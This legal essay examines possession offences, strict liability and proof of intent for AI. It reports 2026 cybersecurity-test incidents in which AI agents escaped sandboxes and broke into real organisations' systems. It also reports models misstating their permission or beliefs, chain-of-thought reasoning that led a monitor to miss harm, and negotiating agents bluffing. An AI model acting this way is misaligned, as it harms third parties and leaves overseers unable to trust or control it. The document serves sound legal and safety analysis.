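# Restricting what AI systems may possess or do without proof of intent

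## What it means to restrict a capability without proving intent

Possession offences are laws that forbid a person to have something dangerous, such as an unlicensed firearm, an explosive or a controlled drug, whether or not the person has hurt anyone with it. They are unusual in criminal law, which mostly punishes people for harm they caused intentionally or knowingly. Lawmakers have begun to extend them to artificial intelligence, where it is hard to rely on intent because there is no agreed way to establish what an AI system "intends", and the people who built it often intended none of what it did.

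The example throughout is an invented rule that no one may possess an AI model that can break into computer networks without human help. A model here is a trained program stored as a large file of numbers, called its weights. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough computing power can run it. The danger is real, since *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows* (Hilbert, 2026) describes an AI system that broke into an outside company while being tested. Suppose police find such a model on a small web-hosting firm's server. What would a prosecutor have to prove?

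### Three questions about the holder's mind

The prosecutor would have to show that the firm controls the server and that the model can do what the rule describes. What else the prosecutor must prove depends on what the drafter meant by "without intent", a phrase that tends to merge three questions: whether the people at the firm knew they had the model, whether they knew what it could do, and whether they meant to misuse it.

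A firm may have a model that can break into computers without knowing the model is there, without knowing what it can do, or without intending any harm. A former contractor may have left the weights in a forgotten folder. The staff may have downloaded the model themselves, taking it for an ordinary coding assistant. Or they may know exactly what it can do and run it against their own machines to find security holes before a criminal does. Intent, here and below, means acting in order to bring about a result. A rule that needs no proof of intent covers the firm that tests its own machines, unless the drafter writes an exception. It need not cover the other two firms, because the drafter can still require proof that a firm knew it had the model and knew what the model could do.

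Most real possession offences still require some form of knowledge. The *Model Penal Code*, the American Law Institute's template for US states, defines possession as an act only if the possessor knowingly procured or received the thing, or was aware of controlling it for long enough to have got rid of it. The forgotten folder would not be an offence under that test. Queensland Courts' standard directions for drug trials require less. The prosecution must prove that the defendant knew the thing was there, but not that the defendant knew which substance it was. An English case, *R v McNamara*, summarised by the legal information site CLIC, falls in between. Mistaking heroin for cannabis is no defence, but someone who genuinely believed ecstasy tablets were sweets may lack the necessary state of mind. By the same reasoning, a firm that thought it had a weaker hacking model would be liable,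 while one that thought it had a translation program might not be.

The closest enacted law to the invented rule is section 72 of the United Kingdom's *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, which makes it an offence to possess a "CSA image-generator". This means a thing "made or adapted" for creating sexual abuse images of children, and "thing" includes a program, electronic information and a service. The maximum sentence is five years in prison. The prosecution need not prove that the possessor planned to create an image, but the accused has a defence if they prove that they neither knew nor had cause to suspect what the thing was. The maker's purpose may still matter, because the words "made or adapted for use" can invite an inquiry into what the maker was trying to build. *Purported intimate image generators*, a neighbouring offence that covers making and supplying but not mere possession, avoids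 that inquiry by using a test of what a reasonable person would consider the thing to be for. The Act received Royal Assent on 29 April 2026, according to the law firm DWF, but in late July the official text still marked the possession offence as not yet in force.

Some possession laws are harsher. In English courts, not knowing what the object was is no defence to the main firearms offences, according to a Court of Appeal judgment on The National Archives website. Washington State made drug possession a felony without any proof of knowledge until 2021, when its supreme court struck down the statute as the only one of its kind in the country, in an opinion released by Washington Courts. But the legal scholar Dubber (2001) writes in *Policing Possession* that "many" American possession statutes, especially drug laws, require no proof of a guilty mind. The two accounts differ partly because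 Dubber includes laws under which holders need not know what drug they have, or how much of it, as well as the rarer ones under which they need not know they have anything. It is therefore reasonable to expect a possession offence to require some knowledge, but not to expect the prosecution to have to prove all of it.

### The act and the fault element

Criminal lawyers split an offence into the act (*actus reus*), which can be an omission or the possession of a thing, and the fault element (*mens rea*), the state of mind or carelessness that the prosecution must also prove. An offence has several parts, and the fault element can differ from one to the next. In the example, one part is controlling the file, and another is that the file is a model with the forbidden capability. The Model Penal Code requires some fault for each material part and defines four kinds, ranked by seriousness.

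| Fault element | State of mind as to a result | Example: an AI system breaks into a hospital's network |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Causing the result is the person's conscious object | An extortionist instructs the system to get in and lock the patient files |
| Knowledge | The person is aware that the result is practically certain | A vendor reads the extortionist's plan and rents out the system anyway, caring only about the fee |
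| Recklessness | The person consciously disregards a substantial and unjustifiable risk | A developer reads reports of the system attacking outside machines during tests, then connects it to the internet unchanged |
| Negligence | The person should be aware of such a risk but is not | A company gives the system open internet access without testing it or reading the developer's warnings |

Recklessness and negligence, the two lowest levels of fault in the Model Penal Code, also require a gross deviation from how a law-abiding or reasonable person would have behaved. Proof of a higher level always satisfies a lower one. If a statute doesn't specify a level of fault, the Code requires at least recklessness.

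Hilbert uses dice to apply the same ladder to the makers of AI. Someone who makes a die that can only land one way has chosen the outcome, while someone who makes a fair die has chosen only the odds. A language model is like a die with an enormous number of sides, so its developer will rarely have acted with the purpose of producing any particular harmful output. The question then becomes whether the developer was reckless or negligent about the risks built into the design. Drafters therefore have good reason to think hard before writing "with intent" into a rule aimed at developers.

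Under the Code, a person who is aware that a fact is highly probable counts as knowing it, unless they actually believe it is false. A firm that strongly suspects its model can break into networks, and avoids the test that would settle the matter, may therefore "know" that it can. None of the Code's four levels of culpability requires knowledge of the law, so a holder who knows all the facts but has never heard of the rule is normally still guilty. The word "wilfully" complicates this. In the Code it means only "knowingly", but in some American regulatory fields, including export controls, it requires proof that the accused knew the conduct was unlawful, according to a practitioners' guide on the legal news site Mondaq.

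### Strict and absolute liability

Liability is culpability-based when it requires proof of purpose, knowledge, recklessness or negligence. It is strict when the prosecution or claimant need not prove fault for at least one part of the offence or claim, though defences may remain. Absolute liability also removes the defence of having been careful.

Australian federal law has two forms of liability that don't require the prosecution to prove fault. According to the Attorney-General's Department's *Division 6 Cases where fault elements are not required*, a reasonable mistake of fact excuses the accused under strict liability but not under absolute liability. If the hosting firm had paid a competent laboratory to test its model, and the laboratory had wrongly reported that it couldn't break into anything, the firm would be excused under strict liability. Under absolute liability it would be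 convicted, though other general defences would still be available. The Department adds that offences with no fault element in any part are rare. Far more often, the prosecution must prove that the core act was intentional, but need not prove fault for some circumstance or result. A rule that applied only if the firm knowingly held the file, whether or not it knew what the file could do, would follow that pattern.

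Other writers use these terms differently. The Model Penal Code uses "absolute liability" where many lawyers would say "strict liability", so it helps to check which defences a proposal for strict AI liability still allows.

How much this matters depends on the kind of proceeding. In a criminal case, the state must prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt, and a convicted person gets a record and may go to prison. In a regulatory case, an agency or court fines a company or orders it to stop, usually on a lower standard of proof and with less stigma. In a civil claim, an injured party sues for compensation. Lawmakers are more willing to drop the fault requirement where the consequences are milder. Under the Model Penal Code, for example, culpability requirements generally do not apply to violations, the lowest grade of offense, which are punishable by a fine but not prison. The example could take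 any of the three forms. Criminal or regulatory liability could apply from the day the weights arrive on the server, while a claim for compensation would ordinarily be possible only after the model had broken into somebody's network.

### Capability, propensity and use

The rule in the example concerns a model's capability, which is what it can do when someone competently prompts, equips or adapts it, whether or not it ever does. Its propensity is how likely it is to do the thing in ordinary operation. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (Romero, Li and colleagues, 2026) draws much the same contrast between what a system can do and what it tends to do. Use is a particular occasion when the model does the thing. For example, a model may be able to break into a bank, refuse nearly every request to try, and never have done it.

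Researchers measure capability and propensity differently. Capability tests treat more as better, since a system succeeds when its ability exceeds the difficulty of the task. Propensity needs another measure because too much caution can ruin a job, and so can too little. The method in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026), on which Romero and colleagues build, gives each test item a lower and an upper bound and predicts success when the system's propensity falls between them. Among systems with similar capabilities, performance varied predictably with propensity. So propensity is a real property that a regulator might care about. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, notes that the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI models already names propensity as a source of risk, alongside capabilities and "affordances", roughly what a model's tools and surroundings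 allow it to do.

A possession rule triggered by propensity has a serious weakness, because the holder can change a model's propensities. In experiments described by Romero and colleagues, researchers moved language models up and down a seven-point scale of traits such as risk aversion simply by changing their instructions. Risk aversion isn't the same as refusing to hack, but *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) points out that jailbreaks, techniques for getting a model past its safeguards, persist after more than twenty years of adversarial research. A thief who copies the weights of a well-behaved model gets its capability and can take their time trying to change its behaviour. The measurements are also new. Romero and colleagues cover 28 propensities, none of them a tendency to break into computers. When an automated rater re-marked their test items, it recovered the intended bounds exactly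 for 30.5 per cent of them, though it came within one level at both ends for 83.2 per cent.

### Who possesses what

Possession means control over a thing, which in the example is a model's weights or a running system that has the capability. In discussions of AI, the possessor may be a person or company that holds a system with a dangerous capability, as the hosting firm does. It may also be an AI agent, a system that uses tools to carry out tasks over many steps with little human direction. An agent might hold a stolen password, attack software or a rented server.

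Current law puts the duty on people and companies in both situations. An AI system is legally property, a mere instrument, as *Operational Agency* (2026) explains, so it cannot owe a duty or own a password. The Model Penal Code limits "person" to human beings and, where relevant, corporations and associations. Even a corporation is normally guilty only if the law can impute a culpable human being's state of mind to it. Hilbert sees no need to make AI systems legal persons, since human choices about objectives, training data, deployment and supervision lie behind everything that present systems do.

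The agent's stolen password is still the harder case. If the company running the agent knows about the password and leaves it where it is, the company possesses it much as it would possess a stolen key in a drawer. If nobody at the company has noticed, the company does not meet the Code's definition of possession, which requires awareness of control. A drafter who wants the law to cover that company has to add something, such as a duty to track what its agents acquire. Otherwise, prosecutors may charge whichever person was closest to the incident. After a self-driving Uber test car killed someone in 2018, prosecutors charged the safety driver but not the company.

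### What such rules are for, and what they risk

The main advantage of these rules is that a ban on possessing a model can be enforced before anyone uses it to break into a hospital's network, rather than only afterwards. Courts also don't have to decide what a developer intended, which may be impossible to prove. The guide on Mondaq observes that the unpredictability of generative AI arguably shields developers wherever the law requires proof that they acted knowingly or wilfully. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* cites deterrence and vigilance as further benefits, and compares developers whose agents escape their control with chemical manufacturers, who are strictly liable for what gets into rivers and public infrastructure. But these rules may punish people who did nothing blameworthy, and that risk grows with every knowledge requirement the drafter removes. They may also forbid useful things,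 because a model that can break into a network can also show its owner where the network is weak. Finally, offences that are easy to prove are easy to overuse. Dubber counted 153 possession offences in New York law, and found that possession accounted for one in five prison or jail sentences the state's courts handed out in 1998. Drugs and guns account for much of that, and AI models may never produce comparable numbers, but an AI possession offence would also have the features that made possession so convenient for prosecutors, with few elements to prove and no victim to find.

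## Deciding whether intent can be proved when an AI system acts

A drafter must first decide whether the prosecution has to prove intent. Laws against breaking into computers usually require this. Intent is rarely the hardest part of a case against a human intruder, because people leave evidence of it when they send messages, buy tools and sell what they steal. When an AI agent breaks in, there may be nobody who wanted it to. This problem became real in the summer of 2026, when several leading AI companies found that their models had entered other organisations' systems during tests.

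### The case for leaving intent out

Ayres and Balkin (2024) point out in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* that much of the law makes liability depend on what someone intended, including parts of criminal law, copyright and free-speech law. Present AI programs, at least, don't have intentions in the way people do, so a company that gives a job to one might escape liability it would have faced if an employee had done the same thing. In American copyright law, for example, damages can reach $150,000 per work if the infringement was "willful", and a language model cannot infringe wilfully.

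Ayres and Balkin propose two techniques that courts already use when they can't tell what someone was thinking. One is to treat people as having intended a result, whatever they actually wanted. In tort law, someone who acts knowing that harm is substantially certain counts as having desired it. The other is to ignore the person's state of mind and compare their conduct with what a reasonable person would have done, as negligence law does. Under their proposal, courts would presume that an AI program intends the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of its actions. Where a human would be liable only for acting with purpose, knowledge or recklessness, the people who design, maintain and run the program would have to meet a standard of reasonableness.

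If a chatbot invents crimes and attributes them to a real person, Ayres and Balkin would ask whether its designers took reasonable care in choosing training material, testing the model and filtering its output, because it makes no sense to ask whether the chatbot was malicious. A court examines the design of a defective product in much the same way. But they keep the ordinary rules on intent for the user. Someone who writes a prompt to get defamatory material about a public figure has a guilty mind, which a court can infer from the prompt.

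Ayres and Balkin also explain why the law sometimes requires proof of what a person actually thought. In *Counterman v. Colorado*, the US Supreme Court required prosecutors in an online threats case to show that the speaker understood the threatening effect of the words, partly because a looser test would deter people from lawful speech. Ayres and Balkin see no reason to extend this requirement to AI programs, which have no liberty to protect and are not silenced by fear of prosecution.

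This is the weakest step in the argument, because a person, not the program, pays the fine or goes to prison. A security researcher who could be convicted for something a model did unexpectedly may well give up lawful research. Ayres and Balkin are persuasive on the two applications they work through, defamation and copyright, but both are civil matters in which the usual penalty for a mistake is money. Using their approach in a criminal statute would mean punishing people for unreasonable design, which is negligence, and legislatures have generally been cautious about imprisoning people for that.

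### Inferring intent from what the system does

Gervais and Nay argue in *The Phantom Agent* that it is too early to give up on intent. They accuse Ayres and Balkin of "metaphysical denial", but the two positions are closer than that suggests, since both would let a court treat a program as if it had intended something. Gervais and Nay differ in wanting the court to look at evidence of how the system behaved.

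Gervais and Nay start from the premise that courts have never observed intent directly. In *Lucy v. Zehmer*, a man who had signed a contract to sell his farm argued that he had been joking, but the court enforced the sale because his words and conduct reasonably conveyed that he was serious. Courts also convict corporations of crimes, even though corporations have no minds. Gervais and Nay conclude that the law can attribute intent to an AI system's conduct for a particular legal purpose without making the system a legal person. The people and companies behind the system would bear the consequences, as an employer does when an employee causes harm at work.

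A court would weigh how far the system chose its own methods, whether it kept pursuing a goal despite obstacles, whether its makers designed it to win people's trust, how hard its behaviour is to explain, and how risky the setting was.

Gervais and Nay tested two of these signs. In one experiment, an agent had to build a small piece of server software in a test environment that kept breaking, with missing components, blocked permissions and corrupted settings. In fifty trials, it never switched to a different goal and rarely just repeated a failed command. Oddly, it succeeded most often when every kind of failure occurred at once, apparently because repairs were hopeless and it had to start again another way. In the other experiment, two agents negotiated a software licence a hundred times. They always reached agreement, but they bluffed by inventing budget limits that were not in their instructions.

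These results show persistence and invention, but persistence is weak evidence of guilt. An agent that sticks to its assigned goal is doing what its user asked, while a prosecutor has to show a purpose to do the forbidden thing. The bluffing is more relevant because nobody asked for it. Neither experiment compared the agents with people. Gervais and Nay also disclose that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, designed and ran both experiments and did the preliminary evaluation with minimal human steering.

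Two of the five factors, whether a system is opaque and whether it works in a hospital, are not evidence of what it was aiming at. A court that attributed intent because nobody could explain the system's behaviour would be doing so when it had the least evidence. This may be a fair way to decide who should compensate a victim, but it would be a poor way to convict anyone. Gervais and Nay accept that a system might meet the threshold for intent in a civil case but not in a criminal one. In criminal cases, they oppose attributing a guilty mind to the machine and would look instead at the human decision to deploy it.

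*Operational Agency* would have courts look for intent in the goals that people built into the system. A court would examine the system's reward function, the formula that scores its behaviour during training, and the examples that its developer used to tune it. A reward for bypassing copyright protection would be direct evidence of intent to infringe. A reward for keeping users engaged whatever the consequences might suggest recklessness or negligence. The court would use warnings and risk scores produced by the system to judge what the developer could foresee, and the safety design to judge how much care the developer took. Hilbert also traces AI behaviour to human choices, and would grade each person's responsibility by how specific their intention was and how foreseeable the result was.

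This approach has the advantage of relying on documents, which courts know how to handle. It works well if somebody wrote the bad goal down, but usually the written goal will be innocent and the system will have found a harmful way to reach it. The test for foresight is instead too broad. *Operational Agency* would count the knowledge in a model's training data towards what its developer should have foreseen. But a model trained on much of the internet has absorbed descriptions of nearly every known danger, so by this test its developer should have foreseen almost everything, and the test would not separate careful developers from careless ones.

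Chiappetta and Mahari (2026), in *Intentionality is a Design Decision*, propose a way to score an AI system's intentionality. Evaluators would give the system between 0 and 4 points for each of five qualities: purpose, foresight, volition (starting things unprompted), commitment over time, and coherence. The average would place the system on one of five levels, with higher levels calling for closer human oversight. The only score they give, about 3.0, is for a hypothetical assistant that drafts contracts. They acknowledge that nobody has validated the method, that human raters may disagree, and that a system could behave differently when tested.

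A court would also have trouble relying on an average. A system with full marks for four qualities and none for foresight averages 3.2, which puts it on the second-highest level even though it anticipates nothing. The score also measures how organised a system's pursuit of goals is, whatever the goals are, so a model that tirelessly repairs security holes could score the same as one that tirelessly exploits them. The scale may help in deciding how much supervision a system needs, which is its intended use, but it would be of little use in proving that anyone intended a break-in.

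*Law-Following AI* (2025) goes further than any of these and would give AI agents themselves legal duties, though not rights. In practice, much of the burden would still fall on people, since anyone deploying an agent in a high-stakes setting such as government would first have to demonstrate that it was designed to obey the law. An examiner can investigate that by looking at the agent's design and behaviour, without deciding what the agent intended.

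### The test intrusions of 2026

The incidents OpenAI and Anthropic have described happened during cybersecurity tests. In a common version, known as capture the flag, the tester asks a model to break into a practice target and retrieve a hidden piece of information. Companies switch off some safeguards for these tests to find out what the model can do.

In July 2026, according to OpenAI's technical report, the company's models escaped an isolated test environment and entered parts of the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. They were looking for material that would help them solve their test. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) calls these actions misaligned with the goals of the assigned tasks. OpenAI learned of a separate incident from Irregular, an outside testing firm. In that case, the testers had told the models that they had no internet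 access, but the models did have access, and the fictional target happened to share its name with a real web domain.

Anthropic then searched its own records, and its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes intrusions into three organisations, also during tests built by Irregular. Anthropic later reported a fourth incident, and a search of about 481 million transcripts found no others of similar severity. Meta has also said that its models hacked real systems during testing, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). The Indian Express reported in September 2026 that Google's Gemini had entered the systems of three companies.

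The obvious American law to apply is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. Its broadest offence covers anyone who "intentionally accesses a computer without authorization" and obtains information by doing so. Another covers anyone who knowingly sends code or commands and intentionally causes damage. Lesser damage offences require only recklessness about the damage, or no fault about it, but they still require intentional access without authorization.

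### The company and its staff

A company acts through people, so a prosecutor would begin with the staff. They did intend a break-in, but into a practice target they were entitled to attack. The doctrine of transferred intent, under which someone who shoots at one person and hits another is still guilty, does not help the prosecutor, because it applies only when the original purpose was criminal.

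In Anthropic's case, the evidence weighs against intent. The models were told in their instructions that they were in a simulation and had no internet access. Anthropic says that neither it nor its partner knew this was untrue, and it halted all its cybersecurity tests on the day it found the first signs of a problem. Both firms could have checked the connections beforehand or watched the logs as the tests ran, but their failure to do so is evidence of carelessness, which the Act does not punish.

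OpenAI's staff knew more. By OpenAI's own account, an internal team saw an agent gain forbidden internet access in late May. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alarm and staff traced the activity to a cybersecurity test, but the on-call team advised that there was no need to stop it. On 5 July, responders found that agents had taken control of an internal software service. They shut it down and made repairs, and testing resumed on 7 July. Within days, the agents were inside Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI did not connect its models with that intrusion until 20 July. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes that the company's monitoring failed to alert the researchers running the test.

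A prosecutor might try to combine what different employees knew. American courts sometimes allow this, and *Operational Agency* cites a case in which a court told jurors to treat the combined knowledge of a bank's employees as the bank's own. Before 8 July, OpenAI's employees together knew that its agents had already escaped their limits and might do so again. That could support an argument for recklessness. It would not show that anyone wanted the agents to enter Hugging Face, because combining employees' knowledge cannot create a purpose that none of them had.

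Proof that someone deliberately gave a model internet access would not prove that they intended what it did there. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that, in a separate test by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, an Anthropic model took unauthorized actions on the internet after testers had intentionally connected it. The decision to connect a model makes the risk easier to foresee, but a person can make that decision without intending the model to break into a stranger's computer.

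### The model and its written reasoning

The model cannot be the defendant, because "whoever" in the Act means people and organisations. But a court that followed Gervais and Nay might still want to know whether the model's conduct looked intentional. Current models write out their reasoning as they work, in what developers call a chain of thought. This appears to be excellent evidence on that question, much as a diary kept during a crime would be for a prosecutor investigating a human suspect.

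In July, Anthropic reported that its models had attacked real systems because they believed these were part of an exercise. It based this mainly on the models' repeated written statements that they were in a simulation. In September, Anthropic withdrew that explanation and said it should not have made such strong claims about what a model believed based solely on what the model said. The later investigation found that the models had tended to discount evidence that their surroundings were real.

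The hardest case is Claude Mythos 5, which published a harmful software package that ran on 15 real systems. Anthropic tested the model's account of itself in several ways, and the results conflict.

| What Anthropic did | What happened |
|---|---|
| Showed pieces of evidence from the incident to fresh copies of the model, one at a time | The copies judged 79 per cent of them to come from real systems. During the incident, the model's reasoning had clearly done so in about 1 per cent of its actions |
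| Replayed the moment when the model settled on its plan, adding signs that the target was real | The model acknowledged that the target might be real in 88 per cent of replays, up from about 11 per cent, but went ahead about as often as before |
| Added a line stating outright that the target was live on the public internet | The model never carried out the original plan, though in 22 per cent of replays it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing |
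| Asked about possible real-world harm, and described the answer as a private note | Admissions of possible harm rose from 13 to 27 per cent |
| Used experimental tools that put a model's internal activity into words | Of 234 actions that referred to a simulation, 44 carried an internal signal that the environment was real |

A prosecutor would rely on the second row. The model went ahead whether or not it had acknowledged that the target might be real, so its belief that it was in a simulation looks like an excuse. The defence would point to the third row, since a plain statement that the target was real stopped the original plan. Anthropic found no evidence that the model was explicitly aware of being misleading, and warns that the tools in the last row can produce fabricated output.

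The Model Penal Code does not treat people as knowing a fact that they believe to be false, however probable it is. Whether Mythos 5 knew it was causing real harm would therefore depend on whether it believed it was in a simulation, and its answers to that question were unstable. When it conceded some chance of real harm and the researchers asked why it was carrying on, it withdrew the concession 56 per cent of the time and stopped or scaled back only 7 per cent. The concession and its withdrawal can't both have been honest reports. Anthropic's researchers sometimes disagreed about what it means for a model to hold a belief.

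Another model, Claude Opus 4.7, wrote plainly that its target was a real company, so the difficulty in its case is authorization. When researchers replayed the incident and asked, it answered 75 per cent of the time that it had permission, apparently reasoning that the company had agreed to take part. When they asked who had given it permission, it always answered that nobody had. Adding a notice that access was forbidden cut the rate at which it touched the company's system from about 69 to 23 per cent, and a firmer note from the operator cut it to zero. Opus 4.7's conduct fits the wording of the Act if "intentionally" covers only the access. If the word also covers the lack of permission, a human who behaved this way would have a defence of honest, if careless, mistake.

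The third model, an internal research system, eventually recognised a real company and stopped. But when Anthropic replayed that moment, the model stopped within ten actions in only 5.5 per cent of the replays. A model put in the same situation twice may act differently, so a single transcript shows only one of the ways the incident could have gone. Replays can show how a model tends to behave, but a criminal charge concerns one occasion, and no number of replays can fully settle why the model acted as it did then.

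A model's written reasoning is useful, but it is weak evidence on its own. Models do not always state what drives their behaviour, as Anthropic notes, citing Betley and colleagues (2026) and its own tests. The reasoning can also mislead whoever reads it. When Anthropic ran an automated monitor over the Mythos 5 transcript, the monitor flagged only about 1 per cent of the actions, because the model's talk of a simulation led it to conclude that nothing was wrong. With the reasoning removed, it flagged about half. The research model's reasoning, by contrast, helped the monitor, which would probably have missed the incident if the model had not written about the harm it was causing.

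Better evidence comes from changing the model's input and checking whether its behaviour changes. A court would need access to the model as it was when it acted, and someone other than the defendant to run the tests. Anthropic did its own analysis and relied heavily on other language models to classify the results. It has since given METR, an independent evaluation group, access to the records for a separate investigation.

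The same investigation also produced ordinary evidence about people. Anthropic had trained two versions of Mythos 5, one with exercises that teach a model to accept failure when a task is impossible. The company released the other version, which its employees found much more usable and which had scored only slightly worse on its safety tests. It now considers leaving out the exercises a mistake that probably made the model behave worse. A court can understand this decision without any theory of machine belief. The company traded some caution for usability on imperfect information, which may or may not have been negligent, but this does not show that anyone intended a break-in.

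### When to keep the intent requirement

Drafters can test this by asking whether prosecutors could still prove intent if the model had written no reasoning. They could if a person directed the misuse. An extortionist who tells an agent to break into a hospital's network leaves evidence of intent in the instructions, the choice of target and probably a ransom demand. The agent's reasoning about its surroundings doesn't matter, because the intent at issue is that of the person who gave the order. The same is true when someone retrains a model to attack a particular company, except that the evidence is in the training examples.

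Intent could not be proved if people set a lawful task, the system chose an unlawful way of doing it, and nobody noticed in time. The incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic fit that description, according to published accounts. In such a case, nobody could be convicted of an offence that requires intent, however serious the damage. California's AB 316 stops defendants in civil cases from arguing that an AI system caused the harm autonomously, but barring that defence does not establish intent. A law meant to cover these cases has to target something that people did or failed to do, such as keeping the model, connecting it to the internet or ignoring an alarm, and has to require something less than intent.

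Some cases fall in between. A manager might tell an agent to get a competitor's price list "however you can". A jury could find intent from that instruction if the manager saw a break-in as one of the ways, but not if the thought never occurred to them. An engineer who watches an agent enter a stranger's network and lets it continue may not want it there, but knows what is happening. The drafter can cover the engineer by writing "intentionally or knowingly". This adds little to the difficulty of proof, because evidence of what a person saw on a screen is much easier to find than evidence of what a model believed.

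The prosecution should not have to prove that someone who possesses a model that can break into networks intended to misuse it, because the rule against possession is meant to apply before anyone has given the model a target. A separate offence of using such a model to enter someone else's network can still require proof of intent for people who direct the attack. The small web-hosting firm with the forgotten file would then not be guilty of the use offence, and its liability for possession would depend on what the drafter requires it to have known.

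## Defining the forbidden capability and the forbidden act

When a law requires intent, a loose definition does limited damage. An offence of possessing "equipment for breaking into computers, with intent to steal" covers an ordinary laptop, but only if its owner intends to steal. Without the intent requirement, every laptop owner would be guilty. The definition alone then has to separate the guilty from the innocent, so the drafter must define both the capability and the forbidden act much more carefully.

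### Four ways to describe the thing

| Approach | What a rule on network break-ins might cover | A text that uses it |
|---|---|---|
| Named list | Any model on a regulator's list | The schedules of the Chemical Weapons Convention |
| Functional description | Any model able to break into a network without human help | The ban on "precursor" traits in a US bill on superintelligence |
| Proxy | Any model that took more than a set amount of computing to train | The pause on advanced AI in the same bill |
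| Design purpose | Any model made or adapted for breaking into networks | The UK offence of possessing a child abuse image generator |

A list that names each banned item gives people the clearest warning. Anyone can look up whether they may have an item, and a court only has to identify it. Lists rarely cover anything harmless, but they omit whatever is new. The US ban on assault weapons, which ran from 1994 to 2004, named some rifles and described others by features such as bayonet mounts and folding stocks. Manufacturers removed the features and kept selling much the same guns. Evading a list of AI models would be easier still. A regulator could identify a listed model by a digital fingerprint of its weights, but changing one number in the file produces a different fingerprint. Adding "and anything derived from it" would help, but prosecutors would then have to prove where a file came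 from. Rival developers' new models would still be lawful, so the list could be out of date within months.

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, bans chemicals according to their intended purpose. The ban covers all toxic chemicals and their precursors, except those intended for permitted purposes such as industry and medicine, "as long as the types and quantities are consistent with such purposes". This rule is known as the general purpose criterion. The treaty also has three schedules of chemicals, which determine what governments must declare and what inspectors may visit. They range from nerve agents such as sarin, which have almost no peaceful use, to chemicals such as phosgene, which factories use in bulk to make plastics. The ban also applies to chemicals that are not on the schedules. Chlorine is unlisted, but it was a chemical weapon when Syrian forces dropped it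 on towns. The Novichok nerve agent used in Salisbury, England, in 2018 was also illegal before the treaty's members agreed to add that family of chemicals to the schedules.

Although the criterion depends partly on intent, a law that leaves intent aside could still use its wording on types and quantities, which an inspector can check. A laboratory developing antidotes can explain a few grams of sarin but not a tonne. Similarly, a company testing its own network could explain running one copy of a hacking model under supervision, but not ten thousand copies connected to the open internet. The comparison does not hold for a single stolen copy, because anyone who has one copy of a model, unlike someone with a few grams of sarin, can make as many more as they like.

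A functional description, such as "able to break into computer networks", covers models from any developer, including models nobody has built yet. Its main fault is excessive breadth. Finding security holes depends heavily on understanding code, so a very good programming assistant may meet the description even though nobody trained it to attack anything. "Able" also needs limits, because almost any large model could learn to break into something with enough retraining, and a very simple program can get into a computer that has no password. The drafter has to state how hard the target must be and how much extra equipment or training the model may be given, and leave the measurement to testers.

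Unlike a list, which goes out of date by covering too little, a functional description goes out of date by covering too much. Its wording can last for decades, but as ordinary models improve, a description that once fitted a handful of dangerous systems may come to fit the assistant on everybody's phone.

A proxy replaces the capability with something easier to measure, usually the number of calculations needed to train the model. A common estimate is

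training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens,

where parameters are the adjustable numbers in the model that are active at any one time, and tokens are the word fragments in its training text. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model released in December 2024, has 37 billion active parameters and learned from 14.8 trillion tokens. That comes to about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, a third of the 10^25 that some laws use as a threshold. Yet it matched or beat the original GPT-4 on many standard tests, and outside researchers put GPT-4, released in March 2023, at about 2 × 10^25. In less than two years, a threshold that would have caught GPT-4 was missing a model at least as capable.

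Computing thresholds also miss small models with specialised training, and improvements made after the main training run by adding tools or letting the model reason for longer. They wrongly cover large models with no dangerous abilities, such as one trained only to translate. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, 2025) proposes a treaty that would limit the scale of AI training. Scher thinks the treaty would be technically sufficient if countries adopted it today, but new development methods could weaken it.

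If a rule uses a threshold based on training compute, developers can tell whether it applies before they start training. A small web-hosting firm with a copy of the model cannot tell from the file, because training compute depends on both the number of parameters and the amount of training text, and the file's size only roughly indicates the first. The threshold is therefore much better suited to a rule about making models than to one about possessing them.

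Defining the capability by its design purpose catches the fewest innocent people. The UK offence of possessing a child abuse image generator covers only generators "made or adapted" for that purpose, so it excludes an ordinary image generator, even if a determined user could get it to produce such an image. The definition works fairly well because someone who wants an abuse generator will often adapt a general model, and doing so can leave evidence, such as the training images. It also goes out of date slowly because it doesn't depend on any particular technology.

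Hacking tools are harder to define in this way, because security professionals use the same programs as criminals. The Budapest Convention, the main international treaty on cybercrime, covers programs "designed or adapted primarily" for offences such as illegal access to a computer. Its drafters didn't think that wording was enough, so they also required intent that someone use the program for an offence, and they excluded authorised testing. AI models pose a further problem, because they may learn to hack as a by-product of learning to program. The OpenAI and Anthropic models that entered other organisations' systems in 2026 were not built for crime, so a rule based on design purpose would not have covered them.

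The European Union has tried to close this gap for "nudification" systems, which produce sexual images of real people without their consent. Its ban, which began to apply on 2 December 2026, depends on the provider's safeguards as well as what the provider built the system for. The provider of a general image generator can stay outside the ban by taking adequate measures to stop users making such images. This test is sensible for a service that runs on the provider's own computers, but poor for weights that people can download, because whoever has them can often retrain the model to remove the safeguards.

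### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act is the most ambitious attempt to ban an AI capability in the United States. It would define the banned capability using both a functional description and a computing threshold, and punish violations with long prison sentences. Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, and Representative Greg Casar, a Democrat from Texas, introduced the bill on 23 September 2026. It has not become law.

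The Sanders bill would permanently forbid anyone to build or deploy artificial superintelligence. A system would count as superintelligent if it outperformed people intellectually in most domains or tasks, or if it could devise and carry out a plan to destroy or disempower humanity (Stan, 2026, *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*).

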